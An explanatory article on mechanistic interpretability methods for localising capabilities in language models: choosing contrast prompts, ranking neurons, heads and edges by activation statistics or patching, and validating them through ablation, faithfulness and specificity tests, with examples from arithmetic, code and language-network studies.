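# Finding the parts of a language model responsible for a capability: selection, ranking and validation

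## What it means to call part of a model responsible for a capability

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token at a time (a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a number). Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good, but the weights have no labels showing which are used for arithmetic and which for grammar. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what such a network computes internally. Much of their work is localisation, which means looking for the parts of a model responsible for a given capability.

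A capability is something the model can do, measured by a performance metric on a set of inputs. For two-digit addition, the inputs could be prompts such as "47 + 63 =", and the metric could be the share of sums the model gets right. A component is any unit of the model that a researcher can score and switch off. Components range from large blocks to single numbers, and the choice between them matters a good deal.

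### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

Nearly all the work on localisation in language models concerns transformers, the standard architecture. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Later work mostly relies on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a residual stream, a running total that starts as the token's vector, and every layer adds to it. A layer has a set of attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each head and each block reads the current total, computes something from it, and adds the result back.

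In symbols, following the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads of that layer have added their part. Unroll this through all the layers and the final stream is just the original token vectors plus everything that any head or block added along the way. The model converts the total at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest score is its best guess.

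Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while MLP blocks work on each position separately. An addition prompt needs both. The answer has to appear after the "=" sign, but the two numbers sit at earlier positions, so attention heads must carry them across. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found this division of labour in Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. A few heads each copy information from one number, or from the operator, to the last position. MLP blocks in the middle and later layers then raise the score of the correct answer. Simple classifiers trained to read the answer from the model's internal vectors succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

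Localisation is practical because the stream is a sum of separate terms. A researcher can delete or replace one term, run the rest of the model and see what changes. However, later components take the altered total as input, so their outputs change too. The measured effect of a head therefore includes its indirect effects through all later components.

### The choice of unit

The output of an MLP block is itself a sum of contributions from thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number. A researcher can therefore switch off one neuron as cleanly as a whole block.

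Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, so researchers built replacement units called learned features. These usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the model's internal vectors as combinations of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a feature, ideally with one meaning. It has become less clear whether learned features are necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with neurons on subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are") and found that around 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which made the neuron sets about as compact as sets of learned features.

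An edge connects a component that adds to the stream to a later component that reads from it. Since all components share the stream, each has a potential edge to every later one.

The choice of unit determines how many parts there are to search. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in recent models with two to four billion weights, but roughly 230,000 to 350,000 MLP neurons. The smallest of these models, Google's Gemma-2-2B, has about 26,500 possible edges between its 234 heads and blocks, and nearly 28 billion between its 239,616 neurons. Testing every head and block separately on 100 prompts takes 23,400 runs of the model, which is manageable, but testing every neuron this way takes almost 24 million. The number of learned features depends on the dictionary set. Li and Subramani used one with 425,984 features for Gemma-2-2B,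 and a wider set for the same model has 1.7 million.

Which part of a model is responsible for a capability can also depend on the unit of analysis, so a claim about the part that does arithmetic has to specify what counts as a part. At the level of heads and blocks, Nikankin and colleagues describe a single circuit for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. At the level of neurons, they analysed four circuits, because roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation.

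### Three things "responsible" can mean

Saying that certain neurons are responsible for addition could mean that they are active during addition, that addition fails without them, or that they serve only addition. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence. Neurons can be active during addition without being necessary for it, and they can be necessary for addition while also serving other tasks.

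Activity is the easiest to establish because the researcher doesn't have to intervene in the model. The researcher runs the model on target inputs, which require the capability, and on contrast inputs, which are matched prompts that don't require it or that call for a different answer, then compares the recorded activations. But a neuron that fires on every sum may be responding to digits or to the "=" sign, and later components might not use its output.

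Researchers test whether addition fails without a component by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with an uninformative value, commonly zero or its average over many prompts. When Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ablated 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. Removing any large enough part of a network does some damage, so Li and Subramani define necessity as the drop in performance beyond what ablating an equally large random set of components causes.

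A set of components can be necessary for a capability even when none of its members is. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then removed the six in every combination. They measured the shift in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. With all six neurons present, it was 0.06. Removing any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so someone testing them one at a time in that setting would have concluded that none of them mattered. Removing all six raised it to 4.56.

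Researchers can also keep the selected set and ablate everything else. They usually judge a circuit this way, where a circuit is a small set of components, often with the edges between them, proposed to carry out a task. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, on a scale where the model with every component ablated scores zero and the intact model scores one. Some tests ablate only part of the model outside the selected set. When Feucht and colleagues kept their 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP block and ablated the other 14,300 or so, addition accuracy stayed at 86%, but the other 31 layers were running as normal.

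Showing that a component serves one task and not others requires testing it on a second task. A block that every prompt depends on will pass a necessity test for addition, but it would also pass one for French grammar. Specificity is how much more the selected set matters for its own capability than for others. To test it, the researcher has to ablate the set and measure the damage to other tasks, or ablate other tasks' sets and measure the damage to addition.

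A specificity result depends heavily on which other tasks the researcher tests. Feucht and colleagues found that the model also uses the 28 neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked what month is six months after August, it appears to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 into February. The neurons are therefore not specific to addition prompts, but they may still be specific to addition, since these calendar questions arguably require it. Damage to a task that involves no addition would be stronger evidence against specificity.

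### Starting from the capability, or from the groups

A capability-first method starts with a capability and looks for the model components responsible for it. It has four steps: choose inputs that need the capability, score every component's importance on those inputs, select a set of components from the resulting ranking, and test that set. Barez and colleagues distinguish this search from query-level work, which traces how a model reached its answer to one prompt.

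Nikankin and colleagues' study of arithmetic uses all four steps. For inputs, they took 100 short prompts per operation that Llama3-8B answered correctly, and set aside another 100 for testing. They scored each component by activation patching, which meant running the model on one prompt, such as "226 - 68 =", while swapping in the component's activation from another, such as "21 + 17 =". If the right answer loses probability and the other prompt's answer gains it, the component was carrying information that affects the answer. Only a few attention heads had much effect, while most MLP blocks had some, so the cut kept few heads and most of the blocks. In the test, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operations. This metric is the score of the correct token relative to the highest-scoring one, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit got 96% of sums correct.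 Because the circuit keeps most of the MLP blocks, it does not localise arithmetic very tightly. Repeating the scoring on neurons inside the middle and later blocks was more informative, as about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness.

A clustering-first method instead groups components by similarity, and only then labels the groups and tests what they do. Similarity can mean several things. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early example on small networks, grouped neurons by the weights connecting them. Shilov and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that tend to influence the same predictions. They estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by how sensitive the prediction was to it, and picked the top five neurons in each layer for each of ten million prompts. They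 then linked neurons that were picked together more often than expected by chance, and ran a standard algorithm to find tightly linked groups.

One of the thousands of communities the method found consists of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 and does addition. Given a sentence that reports 43 active cases and breaks off at "40 at the border and", the intact model continues with "three". Without the eight neurons, it gives "four" a higher probability. The method was not designed to look for sums, although a quarter of the main text collection was mathematical, which must have helped. Feucht and colleagues, who started from chosen arithmetic tasks, also arrived at layer 18 of the same model.

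When a method clusters the parts of a model first and labels the clusters afterwards, the resulting claim can end up being about activity alone. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, into modules and names each one from a language model's summaries of the samples that activate it most. With ten modules, one is named "Algorithmic Programming"; with twenty, it splits into several narrower programming modules. These names describe when a module is active, and it takes a separate experiment to find out whether programming would suffer without it. Shilov and colleagues did ablate their communities, and they also tried building the communities from activations alone, ignoring influence on the prediction. The share of prompts on which at least one community passed the tests then dropped from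 9.9% to under 3%, about what they got by shuffling neurons between communities at random.

A capability-first method returns a set for any collection of prompts, because a ranking always has a top, even when the prompts correspond to nothing in particular inside the model. Shilov and colleagues object that choosing prompts by hand means assuming the model's computation is divided into the same categories people use. A clustering-first method avoids that assumption but may find nothing relevant to the capability someone cares about. Even in their full run, communities accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts. They had a language model sort a large sample of the communities by function, and it classed 42% as completing common phrases and fewer than 4% as doing any kind of retrieval or computation.

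## Choosing inputs that require the capability

Most capability-first methods score a component by comparing its activation on a target input with its activation on a contrast input. If the activation is the same on both inputs, the component scores zero, however much the model depends on it. Activation patching would replace the activation with an identical one, and a gradient estimate would multiply a difference of zero by a sensitivity. The contrast inputs therefore determine which components can appear in the ranking.

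Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods, that the contrast input "defines the task to a large extent". Their example is indirect object identification, where the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". If the contrast prompt replaces a name with a random one, the method looks for whatever makes the model prefer "Mary" to the random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

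Ablating a component by replacing its output with its average also introduces a contrast, because the average depends on which prompts it is taken over. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over arithmetic prompts when they tested their circuit, so an ablated component could still supply whatever it supplies equally on every arithmetic prompt.

### Minimal pairs, corpora and control conditions

In a minimal pair, two prompts differ in one detail that changes the right answer. One common task uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 41. The contrast prompt replaces 1741 with 1701, so almost any two digits will do. The grammar, topic and century are the same in both prompts, so their effects cancel, leaving the components that respond to the "41". Minimal pairs give the tightest control of the three designs, but they only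 work for capabilities that one small edit can switch off or redirect. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes contrast prompts automatically. It reserves paraphrases and added distractor sentences for testing a finished circuit, because they don't produce the change in answer that attribution patching needs.

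Writing code is hard to isolate with a pair of inputs that differ by one edit. A researcher can instead compare a target corpus, such as a collection of Python files, with a reference corpus of general text. This takes little effort because it requires no pairs or answer key. However, the corpora differ in everything that is more common in code, so a neuron that responds to indentation can rank as high as one that tracks a variable's value. A reference corpus more similar to the target reduces this problem. Comparing Python with other programming languages would remove much of what all code has in common, and comparing working programs with scrambled ones would remove differences in vocabulary.

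The third design comes from brain imaging, where researchers compare a condition that needs an ability with a matched control condition that doesn't. To find language areas, they contrast sentences with lists of pronounceable non-words. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, they contrast stories about a false belief with stories about an out-of-date photograph. Both kinds of story involve outdated information, but only the false-belief stories involve someone's beliefs. The items don't have to match word for word, so the design suits capabilities that are too broad for minimal pairs. However, the contrast also includes any accidental difference between the two sets of items.

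Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tried this on 16 models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. For theory of mind they used ten stories of each kind, and for mathematics they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then switched off the top 1% of units, where a unit is one entry in a layer's output vector. This didn't harm performance significantly more than switching off random units or the least active ones. On false-belief tests, switching off the units from the arithmetic contrast did more harm than switching off those from the belief contrast.

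The arithmetic result is less surprising given that the contrast compares hard sums with easy ones. Both need addition and subtraction, so components that perform those operations on every sum cancel out, and the remaining difference mostly reflects difficulty. The contrast was designed this way because the brain network that inspired it responds to difficulty, but this makes it a poor way to find the components that do arithmetic. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) contrasts multi-step arithmetic with questions about stories. These differ in whether they need arithmetic, but also in their subject matter and use of digits.

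The small number of stories may have weakened the belief contrast. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used 100 new items per condition across four sets of materials and did find causal evidence for theory-of-mind units. They also added a stricter statistical test, so the larger sample may not fully explain the different result. They describe their overall evidence as suggestive.

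### Two contrasts for two-digit addition

Suppose the capability is two-digit addition and the model is Llama3-8B, which encodes every number up to 999 as a single token. The table has three target prompts, each with two contrast prompts, one that changes the second number and one that changes the operator. The larger number comes first so that subtraction never gives a negative answer, which would take an extra token.

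| Target prompt | Changed operand | Changed operator |
|---|---|---|
| 64 + 27 = (91) | 64 + 12 = (76) | 64 − 27 = (37) |
| 58 + 31 = (89) | 58 + 24 = (82) | 58 − 31 = (27) |
| 45 + 38 = (83) | 45 + 17 = (62) | 45 − 38 = (7) |

Nikankin and colleagues found three attention heads in this model that copy numbers or operators to the last position and matter for all four operations. Head 21 in layer 16 copies the first number, head 2 in layer 2 copies the operator, and head 13 in layer 15 copies the second number. When only the second number changes, its head should score high, and the heads that copy the first number and the plus sign should score close to zero because their inputs stay the same. When only the operator changes, the operator head should score high and both number heads should score close to zero.

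This prediction assumes that each head carries information only about its own token. Nikankin and colleagues checked this by blocking earlier attention heads from moving information into the positions these heads read from, and the circuit worked as well as before. Their own contrast prompts were random, so the numbers and the operator could change together, and all three heads could appear in one ranking.

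The MLP blocks that promote the answer should score highly under both contrasts, because the answer changes in both, but the high-scoring neurons inside them can differ. Changing only an operand won't reveal a neuron that fires on every addition prompt, whatever the numbers, so finding what distinguishes addition from subtraction requires changing the operator. Changing only the operator won't reveal a neuron that fires whenever the second number is between 20 and 30, whatever the operator, so studying how the model handles the quantities requires changing an operand. Neither contrast will reveal components that recognise digits in general or the "=" sign.

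Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) ran both contrasts on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They scored whole attention and MLP blocks, and at this resolution both contrasts gave similar results. Early MLP blocks mattered at the position of the changed token, and then attention and later MLP blocks mattered at the last position. Separating the heads that carry the operands from those that carry the operator requires scoring heads individually. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) also found separate groups of heads that attend to operands and to operators.

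Stolfo and colleagues then added a control in which the numbers change but the answer doesn't, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The attention blocks mattered in much the same layers as before, which is consistent with their carrying the numbers. The MLP blocks around layer 20 lost most of their effect, which suggests that they carry the result. Neither contrast in the table could have shown this, because the answer changes in both.

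The addition data in *MIB* include finer contrasts. Some pairs change one digit of one number, and others change whether the ones digits produce a carry, such as 27 + 64 against 21 + 60. The carry contrast doesn't fully isolate carrying, because removing a carry means changing at least one digit, so components that only read the digits also contribute to the difference. Digit-level contrasts may still be useful, because *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models solve sums digit by digit, with a separate circuit for each digit position.

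The choice of contrast sometimes matters less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of contrast input for locating the circuit that protein language models, which are trained on amino-acid sequences instead of text, use to find repeated segments. The choice affected the circuit's size more than the mechanism identified, presumably because all four contrasts disrupted the repeat.

### Which items to keep

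Most researchers keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, reasoning that wrong answers add noise. Mueller and colleagues measured addition accuracy of 95% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Gemma-2-2B and 30% for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, so this filter would remove 5% of the sums for Llama but 70% for Qwen. The remaining sums are probably easier than average, so the resulting circuit may be specific to easy sums.

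Keeping only correct answers also hides mechanisms that compete with the right one. *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces errors in balancing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones, and correct answers include only the cases where the sound mechanisms outweighed the faulty ones. A study of errors should keep the wrong answers instead. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) did this for gender bias. In one of its sentences, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", so "she" has to be the doctor. Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer, here the nurse, on about 65% of such prompts, and the study kept only those.

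Solved examples at the start of the prompt can raise accuracy, so fewer items fail the filter. Stolfo and colleagues included two, but Nikankin and colleagues used none because components that read the examples could end up in the circuit without being part of the arithmetic.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the capability, either. If one operand is always 10, the model only has to raise the tens digit, and if the right option in a multiple-choice set is usually B, it may not have to read the question. Varying the operands, balancing the answers and rewording the questions make such shortcuts less useful. *MIB* has six wordings of each sum, from "What is 27 plus 64?" to the bare symbols. The model may also have memorized the answers, especially to well-known test material, so Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write new stories. Before any search begins, Seth and colleagues'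 software checks a dataset for accuracy, balance between answers, duplicate pairs and answer length, but it can't check whether the items need the capability. A direct test is to delete something essential, such as one of the two numbers in a sum, and see whether the model still does better than chance.

Answer length matters because the standard metric compares the scores of two possible next tokens. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes all existing circuit discovery methods as limited to single-token outputs, because attributing an answer across several runs of the model is hard. Llama3-8B can give 91 as one token, but Gemma and Qwen models write it as "9" and then "1". Scoring only the first token in those models would find the components that produce the tens digit but could miss those that produce the units digit.

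Newer methods differ in how they handle longer outputs. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scores chosen tokens in a written chain of reasoning, using contrast prompts with the same format and length but different facts or rules. *RESCUE* (2026) uses feedback from several complete answers to each prompt to learn which components to select.

### How many prompts, and how mixed

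Sample sizes vary widely. Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts for discovery and another 500 for testing, while *MIB* has 34,400 addition prompts for discovery alone but only 110 for one of its multiple-choice tasks. More prompts reduce noise in the average score, but they don't fix a contrast that includes differences unrelated to the capability.

Researchers test a ranking on separate prompts because it can fit quirks of the prompts used to produce it. A random split does little to prevent this when all the prompts come from a few templates, since the test prompts then differ only in the names or numbers filled in. For indirect object identification, Mueller and colleagues also drew the names, objects and templates for each split from separate pools, and they keep one test set private.

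A large and varied collection can also mix several mechanisms without any sign of it in the test score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) combined addition prompts with the unrelated task of recalling which object is in which box, and extracted one circuit from the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as that of circuits found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks clearly rely on different connections. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

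The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject, each with 600 discovery prompts and 200 test prompts. The circuits for two variants worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. They propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. However, circuits with different edges can perform the same computation, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by varying only how common the tokens were.

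### Token positions that do not line up

Replacing a word can change the number of tokens, which misaligns positions within a pair and across a dataset. At each position, attribution patching subtracts the contrast prompt's activations from the target prompt's, so the two prompts must have the same number of tokens. By default, Seth and colleagues' software drops pairs of unequal length, but it can instead pad the contrast prompt with neutral tokens.

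Position 5 may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another, so many automatic methods add up each edge's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues identified two errors this can cause. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of zero and falls to the bottom of the ranking. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

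They measured both errors on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% of the ranking, and favouring small, widespread effects changed 17.5%. Rankings made by the same method on different subsets of the data differed by less than 4%, so sampling noise explains little of either change.

Their position-aware method scores each edge separately at each position, and also scores the links through which an attention head reads from earlier positions. To combine prompts of different lengths, it uses a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. In the war example, "war" fills the subject span, and in another prompt the two words "Black Plague" fill it. The score of an edge $e$ between two spans is

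$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e'),$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $f_x(e)$ contains the edges in prompt $x$ that connect tokens in those two spans, and $g_x(e')$ is the score of one such edge. Scores still add up within a span, so cancellation remains possible in long spans.

Writing schemas by hand takes work, so Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, propose them from sample prompts and then label every prompt. In one version, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens that the studied model's output was most sensitive to.

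On the task about years, the position-aware circuits in GPT-2 Small had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the older kind and were about as faithful. They also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on indirect object identification in both GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, and on the gender-bias prompts in Llama-3-8B. Schemas that Claude wrote with the mask did about as well as human ones. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span, while the human schema separated the century from the last two digits. Small circuits built on this version of Claude's schema were less faithful than those built on the human one.

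In the worst run, only 48% of prompts received a valid labelling, and the main results use the best of three runs. Spans must also appear in a fixed order, so for indirect object identification Haklay and colleagues had to split the prompts into two datasets, one where Mary is named before John and one where John comes first, each with its own schema and circuit.

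## Ranking components by how differently they activate

The way to score components that takes the least compute is to compare their recorded activations on target and contrast inputs. This takes one pass over the data, however many neurons the model has. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, considered perturbing each neuron in turn but rejected the idea because it would take too much compute. Researchers still have to ablate the top-ranked components to learn whether the capability depends on them.

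### Ratios of activity

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, wanted to delete a model's ability to predict code while keeping its other abilities, which they call selective pruning. They noticed that most neurons have an activation near zero on most inputs. They therefore treated zero as a neuron's resting state and measured departures from it in four ways. If $z(d)$ is the neuron's activation on token $d$ of a dataset $D$, and $\bar z$ is its average, the four importance functions are

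$$I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\#\{d : z(d) > 0\}}{|D|}, \qquad I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d} |z(d)|,$$

$$I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d} z(d)^2}, \qquad I_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d} \big(z(d)-\bar z\big)^2}.$$

A neuron's activation can be summarized by the share of tokens on which it is positive, its mean absolute value, its root mean square or its standard deviation. These measures can rank two neurons in opposite orders. For example, one neuron might be at 0 on 99 tokens and at 10 on the hundredth, while another stays at 0.5 on all 100. The second ranks higher by frequency (1 against 0.01) and mean absolute value (0.5 against 0.1), but the first ranks higher by root mean square (1 against 0.5) and standard deviation (about 1 against 0).

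Whichever function the researcher picks, the score of a neuron $n$ is its importance on the target data divided by its importance on the reference data:

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{target}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{reference}}, n) + \epsilon}.$$

Suppose neuron A has a mean absolute activation of 0.9 on code and 0.3 on general text, while neuron B has 2.0 on code and 1.9 on general text. B ranks first by activation on code alone, but A ranks first by the ratio of code activation to general-text activation, which is 3 for A and about 1.05 for B. Someone trying to limit the effect on general text would want the ranking by ratio.

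The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, but it also affects the ranking. Without it, a nearly silent neuron C with averages of 0.003 and 0.0005 has a ratio of 6, twice A's. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01 lowers C's ratio to about 0.3 and leaves A's at 2.9.

Pochinkov and Schoots scored the MLP neurons on 100,000 next-token predictions and deleted the 2% with the highest scores. They then recalculated the scores on the damaged model, because other components sometimes take over when the main ones are gone, and repeated the process 50 times, until no MLP neurons were left. Scoring only once at the start worked about as well early on, but later, deleting more neurons sometimes improved code prediction.

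The largest OPT model they pruned this way was OPT-6.7B. When its accuracy on code had fallen by about 80% of the starting value, its accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. Stopping at a 5% loss on general text removed only about 35% of the accuracy on code. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model can write a working program. The code and general text datasets also differ in format and vocabulary, and Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether they removed knowledge of programming or the ability to handle text laid out like code.

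They also pruned attention neurons, the individual entries of the vector that a head computes before adding its output to the residual stream. The table gives the largest difference over the 50 steps between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. A larger difference means the deletion was more selective.

| Deleted neurons | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
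|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

MLP neurons separated code from general text better than attention neurons did in every model except Pythia. Deleting whole attention heads was less selective than deleting either kind of neuron. Pochinkov and Schoots connect the Pythia result to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off neurons, which was used for OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa but not Pythia. They had expected dropout to make skills more redundant and so harder to separate, but found the opposite. This explanation is a guess, because Pythia is the only language model in the comparison without dropout and its training data also differs from the others'. Among the importance functions, mean absolute value did best for MLP neurons when the aim was to remove code, but not when the aim was to keep code and remove everything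 else.

Python was harder to separate from general code than code was from general text. This is unsurprising, since programming languages have a lot in common and the general code collection includes Python.

Pochinkov had earlier measured this with the separability area. It is based on a plot with accuracy on general data on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the specific skill on the vertical axis, each as a share of its starting value. A pruning run starts at (1, 1) and ends at (0, 0). If every step lowers both accuracies equally, the path is a diagonal. The separability area is the area under the path, scaled so that this diagonal scores 1. A run that destroyed the skill before lowering general accuracy at all would score 0, and a run in the opposite order would score 2. The separability percentage is $100 \times |1 - \text{area}|$, so areas of 0.3 and 1.7 both give 70%.

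On this scale, code separated from general text by up to about 65–75% in the larger OPT and Galactica models. Python separated from other code by roughly 20–35% in the larger models and 0–20% in the smaller ones. The measure gives the end of pruning, when the model barely works, as much weight as the beginning, and it doesn't subtract the score that random pruning would get. The largest gap between the two accuracy drops is easier to interpret, but it describes only the most favourable point in pruning.

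### Neurons for one language among many

A ratio compares two collections. To compare many, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, used language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which starts from the same frequency measure. For each neuron they calculated the probability $p^z$ that it is active on text in language $z$, rescaled these probabilities to $p'^z$ so that they add up to one, and computed

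$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_{z} p'^z \log p'^z.$$

The entropy is low when a neuron fires mostly for one or two languages. With four languages, a neuron that fires on 60% of the tokens in one and 2% in each of the others has an entropy of about 0.40, compared with 1.39 for a neuron that fires equally often in all four. The method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they fire often enough in at least one language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the default cut-off was about 55% of tokens. This cut-off removes nearly silent neurons like C, but it would also remove a neuron that fires only on a rare construct and is essential for processing it.

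Kargaran and colleagues applied it to English and 11 programming languages. For C# and Java, which the model represents much like several other languages, they could not isolate neurons that could be removed without harming the other languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in human languages. Of the neurons it identified for Chinese, 57.6% belonged to a group that also serves Japanese, so a search for neurons exclusive to Chinese would miss them.

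Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, tested LAPE's selections by ablation. They had Llama-3.1-8B write programs in five languages, with three attempts per problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed all the tests. Switching off the 1,693 neurons selected for Java raised the Java score from 49.4% to 51.5% and the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 49.5%. Switching off the Python neurons lowered the Python score by 7.7% and the JavaScript score by 36.4%, in relative terms. With so few attempts, some of these changes may be noise, but language-specific neurons should not produce this pattern. In response, Yin and colleagues multiplied each activation by a gradient to account for the neuron's influence on the output. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of 17 models, found that even a score of this kind gave uneven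 results across languages.

### The language localizer

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, took the contrast between sentences and lists of non-words from brain imaging and applied it to language models almost unchanged. They used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded the output of every layer at the last token. With one unit per entry in each layer's output vector, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries has 131,072 units. They ranked units by Welch's $t$, which divides the difference between the two average activations by the uncertainty in that difference:

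$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{sent}} - \bar a_{\text{non}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{sent}}/240 + s^2_{\text{non}}/240}}.$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the unit's activation across the items in each condition. For a given difference in means, $t$ is higher when activation varies less, so ranking by $t$ can reverse a ranking by ratio. If neurons A and B from the earlier example are measured on 240 items per condition, and their activations have standard deviations of 3 and 0.2, then $t$ is about 2.2 for A and 5.5 for B. B ranks first because its difference, though small, is very reliable.

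AlKhamissi and colleagues set the top-ranked units to zero in ten models and compared the damage with that from zeroing three random sets of the same size. Zeroing just the top 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With its top 1% zeroed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of", but it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1% was zeroed.

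This is much better evidence than a difference in activation alone, but part of the gap may come from replacing activations with zero. The localizer favours units that are more active on sentences. If their activations are also further from zero on ordinary text than those of random units, zeroing them changes the residual stream more, regardless of their function. Random units matched for average activation would be a fairer control. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) instead replaces each neuron's activation with its activation on an alternative input, because zeroing can do damage unrelated to the neuron's function.

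The selected units responded more to natural language than to equations or C++ code, which suggests some selectivity. Ablation can't easily confirm this because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model without its language units can't process a question about anything, so it fails every task presented in words. Among language tasks, ablation hurt performance far more on judging whether a sentence is grammatical than on judging whether a passage answers a question.

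The same procedure worked less well for other abilities. Units selected by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic mattered more than random units in three of ten models. Units selected by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs did so in four of ten. Jamaa and colleagues later tested both contrasts on more models and benchmarks and did not find a reliable effect.

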